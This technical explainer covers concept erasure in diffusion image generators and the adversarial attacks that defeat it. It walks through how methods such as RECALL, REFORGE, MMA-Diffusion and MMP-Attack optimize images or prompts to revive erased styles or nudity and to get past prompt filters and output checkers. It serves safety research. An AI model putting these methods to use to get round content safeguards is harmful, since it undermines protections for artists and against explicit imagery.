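# Attacks on concept-erased image generators that combine an adversarial image with a text prompt

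## What is an erased image generator, and how does it take an image and a prompt together?

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Concept erasure, which many papers call unlearning, changes a trained generator or its sampling process to stop it from depicting a chosen concept, such as a painter's style, a class of objects, or nudity. The resulting generator is called an erased model. If Van Gogh's style has been erased, a prompt for a harbour in that style should produce a harbour in some other style, and the model should be no worse at anything else.

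Many generators also accept an image alongside the prompt, as a starting point, an area to edit or a visual guide. Several published attacks supply an image and a prompt together to make an erased model depict the concept again. How such an attack could work depends on where the image and the prompt enter the generator and which of those places an erasure method alters.

### Latent diffusion

Most of the research uses Stable Diffusion, a latent diffusion model whose code and weights are public. Earlier diffusion models worked directly on pixels, and training the most powerful ones took 150 to 1,000 days of work for a V100 graphics processor, according to *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). Latent diffusion reduces this computation by compressing the image first. An encoder turns an image x into a smaller array of numbers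 z, the latent, and a decoder turns a latent back into an image. The encoder drops detail too fine for a viewer to notice but keeps the two-dimensional layout, so a patch of the latent still corresponds to a patch of the picture.

Diffusion then happens among the latents. During training, the program takes the latent of a captioned picture and mixes random noise into it, and a network, the U-Net, predicts what the noise was. Training lowers the squared error of that prediction:

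L = E ‖ e − e_θ(z_t, t, p) ‖²

Here e is the added noise, z_t is the latent at noise level t, p is the encoded prompt, and e_θ is the U-Net with weights θ. E denotes the average over images, noise levels and noise samples.

To make a picture from a prompt alone, the program first fills a latent with random numbers. The U-Net predicts the noise in the latent, the program subtracts part of it, and the two steps repeat many times. The decoder then turns the result into an image. *What the DAAM* (2022), a study of cross-attention in Stable Diffusion, divides such a generator into three components: a language model that encodes the prompt, the encoder and decoder for images, and the U-Net. The U-Net has about 860 million parameters and the text encoder has 123 million, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026).

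In practice the U-Net makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without it, and the program exaggerates the difference between them:

ê = e_θ(z_t) + s · [ e_θ(z_t, p) − e_θ(z_t) ], with s > 1

This technique, classifier-free guidance, pushes the picture towards the prompt. Two of the best-known erasure methods use the same arithmetic to push the picture away from a concept.

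### Cross-attention

The prompt enters the U-Net through its cross-attention layers. First the text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word). Each cross-attention layer then computes three sets of vectors, which Rombach and colleagues define as follows:

Q = W_Q · φ(z_t),  K = W_K · τ(p),  V = W_V · τ(p)

output = softmax( Q Kᵀ / √d ) · V

Here φ(z_t) is the U-Net's internal representation of the noisy latent, τ(p) is the encoded prompt, d is a scaling constant, and the W's are trained weight matrices. So the queries Q come from the image latent, and the keys K and values V come from the prompt.

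When the prompt is "a parachute over a lake", the layer compares the query at each location in the latent with the key of every token. The softmax turns the results into weights that add up to one. A location whose query fits the key for "parachute" receives mostly the value for "parachute", so the U-Net draws a parachute there. A token's attention map is the grid of its weights across all locations.

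The output therefore depends on both the words, as transformed by W_K and W_V, and what the latent already contains at each position. When the model generates an image from a prompt alone, the latent starts as noise, so at first only the words carry any content. The formula also allows the latent to start as something other than noise.

### Ways of supplying an image

Image-to-image generation replaces the random starting latent with a noised version of a supplied picture. Meng, He and colleagues (2021), in *SDEdit*, introduced the idea for rough guides such as a painting in coarse strokes: add enough noise to drown the unnatural detail of the strokes while the layout survives, then run the usual denoising from there. For a latent diffusion model the noising step is

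z_t = sqrt(a_t) · z + sqrt(1 − a_t) · e

where z is the latent of the supplied image, e is fresh random noise, and a_t is a number that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level t rises.

If a_t = 0.25, the image's latent is multiplied by √0.25 = 0.5 and the noise by √0.75 ≈ 0.87. Generation then starts with traces of the supplied image, mainly its large shapes and colours, and the U-Net's first prediction depends on them. If a_t were 0.01, the latent would be multiplied by only 0.1, and the starting point would be close to ordinary random noise.

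Meng and colleagues put the noise level on a scale from 0, which returns the guide unchanged, to 1, which amounts to a random sample. As they raised it, the pictures became more realistic but less faithful to the guide. Values between 0.3 and 0.6 worked well for reasonable guides.

Inpainting keeps part of a picture and generates the rest. At every step, *RePaint* (2022) puts a noised copy of the known region back in place and takes only the missing region from the model. An image-prompt adapter uses the picture as a second prompt. *IP-Adapter* (2023) adds a cross-attention layer for image features beside each one for text, which adds about 22 million parameters. Editing software also uses inversion, which runs the denoising steps backwards to find a noisy latent from which the model would reproduce a given picture. In *M-ErasureBench* (2025), Weng, Liao and colleagues write that inversion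 was introduced because SDEdit's random noise may overwrite details that an editor wants to keep.

In image-to-image generation, inpainting and inversion, the image enters through the latent, which supplies the queries in cross-attention. With an adapter, the image enters through a separate attention layer. In both cases, it does not pass through the text encoder.

### Forgetting and preservation

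*Image Can Bring Your Memory Back* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines erasure by two aims, forgetting and preservation. Forgetting requires that the erased model's outputs have nothing in common with the original model's when the prompt is about an erased concept. Preservation requires that the two models' outputs for every other concept stay above some threshold of perceptual similarity. Both conditions consider only text prompts, and the attacks exploit the omission of image inputs.

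*MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides forgetting into efficacy, which concerns the exact phrase, and generality, which concerns its synonyms. It calls preservation "specificity". *Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) uses the terms robustness and locality, and gives the example of a model that no longer draws a "car" but still draws a "jeep". The aims conflict because a method broad enough to erase jeeps may well erase tractors too.

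Retraining an image generator without the unwanted pictures takes a lot of computation and may only partly work. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska et al., 2023) examines Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on data without explicit images and took 150,000 GPU-hours. On a benchmark of 4,703 prompts, a detector still found exposed body parts in 417 of its images, compared with 796 for version 1.4. These limits explain much of the interest in editing a finished model.

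### The main families of erasure

*Fine-tuning.* The method that the same paper introduced, Erased Stable Diffusion or ESD, needs only the name of the concept. It keeps one frozen copy of the U-Net, e₀, and trains another so that its prediction for the concept c matches this target:

e₀(z_t) − η · [ e₀(z_t, c) − e₀(z_t) ]

This is the guidance formula with the sign reversed, so the trained copy learns to move away from the concept instead of towards it, as the original did. The parameter η sets how strongly it moves away, and training takes 1,000 steps.

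The effect of erasure depends on which weights are trained. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of cars made from different prompts. Cross-attention contributed to the car only when the prompt contained the word "car", while self-attention, in which parts of the image attend to one another, contributed regardless. They called the cross-attention weights a "gateway to the prompt" and proposed two variants of their method. ESD-x tunes only those weights and removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt names him, with little effect on other artists. ESD-u tunes the remaining layers and removes the style more globally, including aspects that other artists share. They recommended ESD-x for styles and ESD-u for concepts such as nudity that may appear unprompted.

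*Closed-form edits.* Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, dispensed with training. Their method, UCE, replaces the matrices W_K and W_V with new ones that solve a least-squares problem:

minimize over W:  Σ_{c in E} ‖ W c − W_old c* ‖² + Σ_{c in P} ‖ W c − W_old c ‖²

E is the set of concepts to erase, P the set to preserve, and c* a harmless substitute for c, such as "art" for an artist's name. The first sum makes the erased name produce the keys and values of the substitute, and the second keeps the preserved names' keys and values as they were. The problem has an exact solution, which takes less than a minute to compute. UCE could erase 100 artists before image quality suffered. At 500, FID, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images (lower is better), rose from about 14 to 72.

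An edit of this kind changes what the model generates from a concept's name, but another vector can still produce the erased concept. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this by solving for the embedding c′ whose keys and values in the edited model come closest to those of c in the original. Feeding c′ to a UCE-edited model brought the erased concept back. The paper's own method, RECE, repeatedly finds c′ and erases it with the UCE formula, which takes about three seconds in total. A penalty on the size of c′ limits the damage to unrelated concepts. On the benchmark of 4,703 prompts, a detector counted 646 exposed body parts in the output of unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE.

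MACE addresses a subtler leak that arises because the text encoder mixes information between words. The words around "airplane" in a prompt carry some trace of the airplane, and Lu and colleagues found that such traces are enough to bring a concept back. MACE first applies a closed-form edit that maps the neighbouring words to what they would have been if the prompt had said "sky" instead. It then trains a small add-on to the weights (a LoRA module) for each concept, which suppresses the attention map of the concept's own tokens, and merges the modules with another closed-form step. This hybrid of closed-form editing and fine-tuning handles up to 100 concepts.

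*Safe Latent Diffusion* (SLD; Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) suppresses unwanted content during sampling, without changing the model's weights. At each step, SLD adds a third noise prediction, conditioned on a text that describes the unwanted content, and uses it to steer the image away from that content. To preserve the overall composition, it applies this correction only after a warm-up period, and only to elements of the latent where the prompt is pushing the image towards the unwanted content.

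*ConceptPrune* (Chavhan, Li and Hospedales, 2024) erases a concept by pruning weights in the feed-forward layers that follow attention. The method runs Stable Diffusion on pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a cat in Van Gogh style and a plain cat, and scores each weight by its size times the strength of the signal reaching it. It then sets to zero the weights that rank near the top for the styled prompt and score higher there than for the plain one. Removing about 0.12% of all weights was enough. In most cases, the scores were needed from only the first ten or so of 50 denoising steps, which suggests that the model determines style and object early.

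*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents AdvUnlearn, an adversarial training method that alternates between finding a prompt that revives the concept and retraining the model against that prompt. Adding only this loop to ESD cut the success of one text-only attack from 73% to 43%, but it badly reduced image quality, raising FID from about 18 to 26. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a set of ordinary prompts on which the retrained model must stay close to the original. They also found that training the text encoder worked better than training the U-Net. Receler also uses adversarial training. Huang and colleagues insert small eraser modules, amounting to 0.37% of the U-Net's parameters, after each cross-attention layer. They train these modules in alternation with adversarial prompt vectors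 and penalize any change outside the region where the concept appears.

Papers classify these methods differently. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) distinguishes inference-time, training-based and editing-based erasure, whereas *TEA* (2026) distinguishes only training-based and training-free. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) classifies MACE as attention-based and groups AdvUnlearn with ESD, presumably because the two share an objective. For attacks that involve an image, it is more useful to classify methods by where they act in the model. UCE and RECE change only how the U-Net processes text, and AdvUnlearn in its preferred form changes only the text encoder. ESD-u, ConceptPrune and Receler alter or add parts of the U-Net that process the image.

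The description above applies to Stable Diffusion, and newer generators differ. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) studies flow-matching models, whose network predicts a velocity instead of noise, and adapts the ESD loss to them as a baseline. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that UCE can be applied to any architecture with linear cross-attention projections. MACE relies on a denoising schedule, so it can't be applied to autoregressive models.

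### Prompt filters and output checkers

Erasure is one of several safeguards, and *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) describes it as intervening in the generative process itself. A prompt filter instead accepts or rejects the text before generation, and an output checker accepts or rejects the generated image before the user sees it. Stable Diffusion comes with an output checker, an image classifier that replaces any image it flags as unsafe with a black one.

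*REFORGE* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists several drawbacks of filters. A prompt filter may block harmless requests, and an output checker slows the service and wastes computation on pictures it discards. A more serious problem with public models is that anyone who runs the code can delete the filter. Schramowski and colleagues tried an image website with prompts whose output they knew the checker would withhold, and the site produced the images without any apparent restriction. Users who can reach a model only through a company's interface cannot remove the filter, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that filtering is effective there. SLD acts during generation, as erasure does, but a user with the code can switch it off like a filter. Copies of an erased model's weights keep the erasure, and a service can combine erasure with a prompt filter and an output checker.

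### The first attacks

Gandikota and colleagues claimed that no one could circumvent ESD even with access to the weights, but the first attacks disproved this using only text prompts, with no starting image. P4D (Prompting4Debugging) searches for a prompt that makes the erased model's noise predictions match those the original model makes for the concept. It needs the original model as a guide and white-box access to the target model (its weights and gradients). UnlearnDiffAtk also needs white-box access but does not need the original model. It relies instead on the ability of a diffusion model to classify images, which saves computation. Ring-A-Bell needs no access to the target model. It derives a vector for the concept from the difference between prompts that contain the concept and prompts that do not, then uses a genetic algorithm to find a prompt that matches the vector. These results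 prompted the adversarial training used in AdvUnlearn and Receler, and Weng and colleagues observe that text-driven attacks are much less effective against both methods.

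## What does it mean to optimize the image and the prompt jointly?

An attacker who supplies both an image and a prompt has two things to choose. Write G for the erased model, x for an ordinary starting image, d for a change to that image, p for the prompt and c for the erased concept. The attacker looks for the pair that solves

minimize over d and p:  L( G(x + d, p), c )

subject to  ‖d‖ ≤ ε  and  p ∈ P

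The loss L falls as the output shows more of the concept. The limit ε caps the size of the image change d, and the prompt p must come from P, the set of prompts the attacker may use, such as short prompts with no word from a filter's list. Because G starts from random noise, L is, strictly speaking, an average over noise samples. Joint optimization searches over both d and p to lower L.

Without the limit on d, the problem has a trivial solution. The attacker could supply a photograph of a parachute, and image-to-image generation at a low noise level would return it almost unchanged. That output would be poor evidence that the erased model can still generate a parachute.

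Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, also require the output to stay within a set semantic distance of the target prompt. They do this because an attack can score well by fooling the concept detector without bringing the concept back. They check this distance with CLIP, a pair of encoders that map images and texts to vectors in a shared space.

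*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) gives a similar formula. The erased model receives an adversarial latent and an adversarial prompt, and the formula measures how far the output is from an image of the concept. Most of the attacks the survey reviews change only the prompt or its embedding.

### Searching over images and over words

The image is easier to optimize than the prompt. Pixels and latents are continuous, so a slightly altered image is still an image, and the gradient of L gives the direction in which to alter each pixel. The attack uses projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in that direction and shrinks d back to the limit if it has grown too large. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2023) used this method in *MMA-Diffusion* for the image half of an attack on prompt filters and output checkers.

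Words cannot be changed in small steps, since no word lies one per cent of the way from "lake" to "parachute". Trying every combination is also infeasible, because 40,000 tokens can fill four positions in about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ ways.

Some attacks therefore optimize the prompt by replacing tokens. The text half of MMA-Diffusion starts from random tokens and uses gradients to estimate which replacements at each position would help most. It then computes the actual loss for a sample of the resulting prompts, keeps the best one and repeats. It uses the gradient only to shortlist candidates, because gradients describe the effect of small changes and replacing a token is a large change.

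Relaxation instead lets the vector that represents a token vary freely, like a pixel. The difficulty is that the best vector corresponds to no real word. CCE, a text-only attack, keeps the vector anyway. UnlearnDiffAtk minimizes the same objective but has to end with real tokens, which requires a more complicated procedure, as the supplement to *SuMa* (2025), a paper on an erasure method, notes. An attacker who runs the model's code can use a free vector, but it can't be typed into a prompt box.

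A compromise called straight-through estimation rounds each free vector to the nearest word before computing the loss, then ignores the rounding when computing the gradient. The gradient is reliable only while the free vector stays close to a real word. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multi-modal Vulnerability of Diffusion Models*, used this technique to make a generator draw an unrequested object. The object appeared in 87.2% of images when the search began from the permitted word closest to the object's name, and in 78.3% when it began from an end-of-text token. That token was outside the permitted vocabulary, and the first rounding step moved it to a distant word.

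A language model can also search for prompts. In *ReLAPSe* (2026), it writes candidates, and the program measures how much each one improves the erased model's noise predictions compared with using no prompt. Reinforcement learning uses that improvement as the reward, so the language model gradually writes better candidates.

The two kinds of search can differ greatly in running time. Zou and colleagues timed several attacks on one graphics card. Each adversarial example took about 290 seconds with SneakyPrompt, a prompt search based on reinforcement learning, 320 with Ring-A-Bell and 1,000 with the text half of MMA-Diffusion. Their own image search, REFORGE, took about 35. Some of this speed advantage comes from REFORGE's loss, which compares two latents and so does not require a full run of the generator at each step.

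A joint search has to combine a continuous search over the image with a discrete search over the prompt, or with a relaxed version of the latter. Updating both inputs at every step can be unstable, because each update changes the objective for the other. To avoid this, *JECA^2* (2026), an attack on models that judge whether images are fake, alternates between updating the image with the prompt embeddings fixed and updating the embeddings with the image fixed.

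### When a joint search helps

Whether a joint search is worth doing depends on how the image and the prompt combine. Suppose a developer has erased parachutes from a model, and an attacker can use either the original image or a changed one, with either the original prompt or a changed one. A detector scores each output from 0 to 1 for the presence of a parachute.

| | Original prompt | Changed prompt |
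|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Changed image | 0.2 | 0.9 |

An attacker who starts from the original pair, which scores 0.3, and changes one input at a time sees the score fall to 0.2 either way, and so keeps the original pair. Finding the best image for the original prompt and the best prompt for the original image, then combining the two, also gives the original pair. The attacker has to search over pairs to find the one that scores 0.9.

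Now suppose that the contributions simply add. The changed image is worth an extra 0.2 and the changed prompt an extra 0.1:

| | Original prompt | Changed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Changed image | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Changing one input at a time now leads directly to 0.6, the best score available. The same holds for any number of images and prompts if the score has the form a(image) + b(prompt) and the limits on the two inputs are separate. The image with the highest a is then the best choice for any prompt, and the prompt with the highest b is the best choice for any image. Two separate searches therefore find the best pair, and a joint search can't find a better one. A joint search may also need far more evaluations. With 1,000 candidate images and 1,000 candidate prompts, separate searches need 2,000 evaluations, while checking every pair needs a million.

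The departure from simple addition, or interaction, is

S(both changed) − S(image changed) − S(prompt changed) + S(neither changed)

where S is the score. It comes to 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.8 in the first table and to zero in the second. Interaction alone does not defeat a one-at-a-time search, however. If the single changes in the first table had scored 0.4 and 0.5, the interaction would still be 0.3, but every step towards 0.9 would be an improvement. The search gets stuck only when neither change helps by itself.

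An alternating search counts as joint optimization if it uses one loss for both inputs, but it can get stuck in the same way. If it accepts only improvements, it too stays at 0.3 in the first table. Real images can be changed by many small amounts, so an alternating search has more ways to get unstuck than it does in a table with four cells.

There is some reason to expect the image and prompt to interact in a real generator, because in cross-attention a word's effect depends on what the latent already contains. The attention formula is not enough to determine how large the interaction is, or whether changing only the image or only the prompt would fail. Finding out would require scoring all four combinations of the original and changed image with the original and changed prompt.

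Those scores should also be graded rather than yes-or-no, because a detector's threshold can itself produce an interaction. Say the original pair scores 0.3, each change adds 0.15, and the detector reports a parachute above 0.5. Either change alone gives 0.45, which counts as a failure, and both together give 0.6, a success. Judging by attack success rates, the two changes would appear to depend on each other, although their effects on the score simply add.

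### How the published attacks divide

Papers call many attacks multimodal or joint, but these words cover several different procedures. It is more reliable to classify an attack by which inputs it updates and under which loss.

Some attacks on vision-language models, which take an image and a text and reply in text, update both inputs under one loss. *PBI-Attack* (2024) adds to the text whatever most raises a toxicity score given the current image, then uses the same score to choose an addition to the image given the new text, and repeats. The survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (2024) lists another such attack, UMK, which optimizes the image and the text simultaneously.

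A dozen searches of preprints and the wider web in December 2026 found no attack on erased image generators that updates both the image and the prompt under one loss. This is consistent with a comparison table by Li and colleagues, which lists six attacks on erased models, each with a single attack variable: a text embedding, prompt tokens, an image latent or an initial latent. It is therefore unknown whether joint optimization would beat the existing attacks on these models.

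Other attacks optimize the image and the prompt separately, each for its own purpose, and then combine them. MMA-Diffusion searches for a prompt whose embedding matches that of a forbidden prompt, and separately for an image change that gets the output past the output checker. Its text objective doesn't include the image, while its image objective treats the prompt as fixed. *Universally Unfiltered and Unseen* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced U3-Attack, which pairs a reusable image patch with a set of paraphrases for blocked words. *MPDA* (Peng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is similar, but it doesn't optimize the base image. It generates that image from a harmless part of the prompt and uses a language model to rewrite the rest. These attacks mainly target prompt filters and output checkers. Separate optimization is a natural choice against a prompt filter because the filter's decision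 doesn't depend on the image.

Most attacks designed for erased models with an image input optimize the image and leave the prompt unchanged. RECALL, introduced by Liu and colleagues, optimizes the image with white-box access, while REFORGE does so on a proxy model, a public model that stands in for the target. RECALL's loss compares noise predictions that the U-Net makes using the prompt, so a different prompt would lead the search to a different image. In REFORGE, the prompt is not part of the loss and only influences how strongly each region of the image changes.

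Two attacks on generators with no erased concepts also keep the prompt fixed. PReMA, from *Security Risk of Misalignment between Text and Image in Multi-modal Model* (Wang, Ge and Wang, 2025), targets image editors, including those that allow only predefined prompts. *Mirage* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small image change to get past output checkers.

Li and colleagues' own attack, IVO, also fixes the prompt, but it optimizes the initial latent from which denoising starts instead of an image that the generator would encode and noise. It starts from the inverted latent of a reference image and adjusts that latent until the erased model's predictions match the original model's for the same prompt, while a second loss term keeps the output close to the prompt's meaning. An attacker therefore needs the original model, white-box access to the erased one, and the ability to set the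 starting latent directly, which requires more access than uploading a picture.

*TINA* (2026) bypasses the prompt altogether, so it is not a split attack. Weng and colleagues use "multimodal" to mean that their benchmark tests prompts, learned embeddings and inverted latents as three separate settings.

### MMP-Attack: image features, but no image input

An attack can also use image features in its loss while changing only the prompt. MMP-Attack, by Yang, Bai and colleagues, adds a few tokens to the end of a prompt so that an ordinary generator replaces the requested object with another, such as drawing a bird instead of a car.

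The method came from a comparison of text and image embeddings. Yang, Bai and colleagues filled 100 sentence templates with four subjects (cat, dog, bird and person), then embedded the 400 prompts and the pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from them. The pictures clustered by subject, but the prompts did not, because the encoder gave weight to the whole sentence. Prompts from the same template could therefore lie close together even when their subjects differed. This makes similarity to a target text an unreliable sign that the generator will draw the target object.

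MMP-Attack therefore adds a picture to the objective:

maximize over s:  cos(v, v_image) + λ · cos(v, v_text)

Here s is the suffix and v is the CLIP embedding of the prompt with the suffix attached. v_image is the embedding of a picture of the target object, and v_text is the embedding of the phrase "a photo of" followed by the object's name. The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and λ sets the weight of the text term. Only s changes during the search. The search uses the picture to choose the words, but the generator never receives the picture, so MMP-Attack is a text-only attack.

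Yang, Bai and colleagues tested 20 pairs of objects with 100 images each. To imitate a prompt filter, they removed the 20 closest synonyms of the target object from the vocabulary. A four-token suffix removed the original object and produced the target in 81.8% of images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 86.4% from version 2.1. An adapted version of MMA-Diffusion's text search reached 43.2% and 29.9%. Suffixes found on version 1.4 worked on version 2.1 in 50.4% of images.

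The image accounts for much of this success. When λ is zero, the objective uses only the image. Results improved as λ rose to 0.1, then worsened rapidly as λ rose further and gave the text term more weight.

The tokens in one suffix showed the same pattern as the inputs in the first two-by-two table. Adding any one of its four tokens to a prompt for a car still produced cars, while adding all four produced birds. This is a single example from an ordinary generator, but it shows that changes that fail separately can succeed together.

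The most similar attack on erased models is UnlearnDiffAtk, from *To Generate or Not?* (2023). It also searches only for a prompt, and Zou and colleagues note that it uses a reference image to make the search more efficient.

### What papers mean by "joint"

The overview of RECALL states that the attack "jointly optimizes" an adversarial image with a reference image as guidance. But its formulation minimizes the loss over the adversarial image alone, while the prompt and the reference image together guide the search. Liu and colleagues write that they keep the prompt unchanged.

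Shi and colleagues also use the word "jointly", but for aligning an image with a target text or picture, and they leave the user's prompt unchanged. Yan and colleagues use it for deploying a prompt and an image together after optimizing them separately. Even in its "Joint Optimization" section, *JECA^2* uses different losses for the image and the prompt embeddings.

RECALL optimizes the image but keeps the prompt fixed. Its results can therefore show how well an optimized image works with a given prompt, but not whether changing the prompt at the same time would have brought the concept back more often.

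## How is an image optimized to work with a prompt that names the erased concept?

Suppose a developer has erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion, and an attacker wants a harbour painted in that style. With RECALL or REFORGE, the attacker writes a prompt that names Van Gogh and prepares an image to go with it. Both methods start from a reference image in the erased style, such as a Van Gogh wheat field. RECALL then uses the erased model's noise predictions to alter an image, while REFORGE doesn't use the erased model until the image is finished.

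### How RECALL prepares the image

RECALL, which Liu and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, starts from an image that is one quarter reference and three quarters random noise:

x_start = 0.25 · x_ref + 0.75 · noise

The wheat field is now faint. Liu and colleagues chose this mixture to make the outputs more varied and to let the prompt determine more of the picture. A clean copy of the wheat field would make the output look more like a wheat field, even though the prompt describes a harbour.

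The image encoder turns the reference and starting images into latents, z_ref and z_adv. The search changes only z_adv. Because the latents go straight into the U-Net, the encoder does not have to run again at every update, as it would if the search changed pixels.

The program then works through 50 noise levels, from the noisiest to the least noisy. At each level t it adds noise to both latents by the formula for image-to-image generation, runs the erased model's U-Net on the noisy latents z_ref,t and z_adv,t, and compares the two predictions:

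L = ‖ e_u(z_ref,t, t, p) − e_u(z_adv,t, t, p) ‖²

Here e_u is the erased model's noise prediction and p is the encoded prompt, which is the same in both predictions. The squared error L is small when the U-Net responds to the two latents in nearly the same way. RECALL compares the erased model's responses to two pictures, whereas P4D compares the erased model with the original. The reference image therefore replaces the original model, and the attacker does not need a copy of it.

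RECALL adds each new gradient of L to a decaying sum of the earlier ones. This technique is called momentum, and *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, 2017) applied it to attacks on image classifiers. RECALL then moves every number in the latent up or down by 0.001, depending on the sign of the sum. The step stays the same size however small the gradient is, which matters at high noise levels, where the gradient may be very small. For example, when a_t, which sets how much of each latent survives the noise, is 0.01, the two noisy latents differ by only a tenth as much as the clean ones.

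At every fifth noise level, the program also adds 5% of the reference latent to z_adv. Liu and colleagues describe this as a way to keep the two latents semantically consistent. The attack stops as soon as Van Gogh's style reappears in the output, and it fails if the style has not reappeared by the last noise level. A detector or a person must therefore check outputs during the attack, even though the loss uses no classifier.

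Finally, the decoder turns z_adv into an ordinary image, and the erased model receives that image with the unchanged prompt. The model encodes the image again, adds fresh noise and denoises the result. Decoding z_adv lets the attack use a normal image-to-image interface, which does not accept IVO's optimized latent.

The algorithm in the paper's appendix starts this last stage at the highest noise level in the schedule. As in any image-to-image generation, only a weak trace of the supplied image would survive at that level. The image clearly affects the results, so either a weak trace is enough or the experiments started from a lower noise level than the algorithm implies.

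### Where the loss is lowest

The effect of the loss depends on whether the two latents receive the same noise. The formula in the main text doesn't specify this, but the algorithm in the appendix draws one noise sample per level and uses it for both. If z_adv equals z_ref, the U-Net therefore makes the same prediction for both, and L is zero. L is a squared error and can't be negative, so z_ref is a global minimum. Minimizing L therefore pushes z_adv towards the latent of the image that the attacker supplied.

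With separate noise samples, the loss L would not be zero even when the latent matched the reference. A U-Net that predicted the noise perfectly would make two different predictions for these identical latents, and L would average 2 for each number in the latent.

Neither the prompt nor the erasure affects the loss at this minimum. To see what they do affect, suppose that each latent were a single number and that the U-Net's prediction changed by k for each unit of change in its noisy input. The loss would be

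L = k² · a_t · (z_ref − z_adv)²

The prompt and the model's weights determine k. A different prompt or erasure method makes the loss steeper or flatter, but its lowest point stays at z_adv = z_ref as long as k isn't zero. A real latent has thousands of numbers that affect one another's gradients, so the prompt and the weights also influence the path the search takes.

The reference may not be the only minimum. From a noise prediction, one can calculate the clean latent that the U-Net expects to find behind the noise. Call the difference between that expected latent and the actual one the U-Net's correction, c. Substituting the noising formula into the loss gives

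L = a_t / (1 − a_t) · ‖ c_ref − c_adv ‖²

At a given noise level, the loss L compares how the erased model would correct the two pictures. Given a prompt that names Van Gogh, the model might correct the wheat field by flattening its brushwork, and L is low if it would correct the adversarial latent in the same way. But L is also zero for any two latents that the model would leave unchanged, whatever they depict, so a low loss doesn't guarantee that the adversarial image contains Van Gogh's style. This makes the other uses of the reference, in the starting image and the periodic additions, more important.

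RECALL also sets no explicit limit on how far the image may change, so the search could end at a trivial solution, the reference image itself. Liu and colleagues tried the unaltered reference with the same prompts, and it brought back Van Gogh's style in 37% of attempts on average, compared with 97% for RECALL. Reaching the trivial solution would therefore defeat the purpose of the attack, and the most effective images appear to be ones the search passes through before it gets there.

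There are at least two plausible reasons for this. An image that is still mostly noise lets the prompt determine the subject and contribute to the style. The stopping rule also lets the attack try a series of slightly different images and keep the first that succeeds, which is not possible with the unaltered reference alone. Liu and colleagues found that most successful attacks finish early in the series. After ten of the 50 noise levels, with 20 updates at each, the gradient steps can have changed each number in the latent by at most 0.2.

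### A plus sign in the update

The paper first states the search as ordinary gradient descent, in which the program subtracts the gradient to make the loss smaller. The more detailed formula adds it:

z_adv ← z_adv + 0.001 · sign(v)

Here v is the accumulated gradient of L. According to the overview, the updates minimize the loss, but adding the gradient increases it. The algorithm in the appendix has the same plus sign, and the paper's first version describes the updates as "gradient ascent".

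In the one-number example, suppose z_ref is 1 and z_adv is 0.25. The gradient of the loss with respect to z_adv is then −1.5 · k² · a_t, which is negative. With a step size of 0.001, subtracting the gradient's sign moves z_adv to 0.251, closer to the reference, while adding it moves z_adv to 0.249, farther away.

The plus sign may come from the momentum method that RECALL adapts. An attack on a classifier usually adds the gradient to increase the classifier's loss. If Liu and colleagues' code negates the loss before adding the gradient, or subtracts the gradient, only the printed formula is wrong, and the analysis of the minimum applies to their experiments. If the code follows the printed formula, the gradient pushes the U-Net's two predictions apart, and the reference enters z_adv only through the starting mixture and the periodic additions. Checking the released code would show which is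 the case.

The reported results don't show whether the updates lower or raise the loss. Liu and colleagues varied the step size on models from which they had erased Van Gogh's style or churches. The attack succeeded more often as they reduced the step size from 0.1 to 0.001, then less often when they reduced it further. The updates therefore make some difference, but changing the step size can't show which way they move the loss.

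The algorithm also computes the gradient only once at each noise level and reuses it for every update at that level. Repeatedly adding the same gradient to the momentum sum can't change the sum's direction, so momentum matters only if the program carries the sum over from one noise level to the next, which the algorithm does not make clear.

### What the reference contributes to RECALL

The periodic additions are large compared with the gradient steps. Where a number in the reference latent is 1, each addition increases the corresponding number in z_adv by 0.05, as much as 50 gradient steps in the same direction. Where the reference value is 2, each addition contributes as much as all 100 gradient steps between additions could.

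As printed in the appendix, the program adds 5% of the reference latent ten times over a full run, for a total of half the reference. It does this without reducing what is already there. A weighted average that took 5% from the reference each time would instead contain about 60% of the earlier latent and 40% of the reference after ten rounds, if nothing else changed. Once z_adv equalled z_ref, an average would leave it unchanged, while the printed addition would increase it to 1.05 · z_ref.

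Liu and colleagues also tested the attack without these additions, leaving only the gradient updates and the quarter of the reference in the starting image. The success rate fell from 92% to 52% on a model from which ESD had erased Van Gogh's style, and from 100% to 68% on the UCE version. A test that kept the additions but dropped the gradient updates would show how much the optimization adds to blending in the reference.

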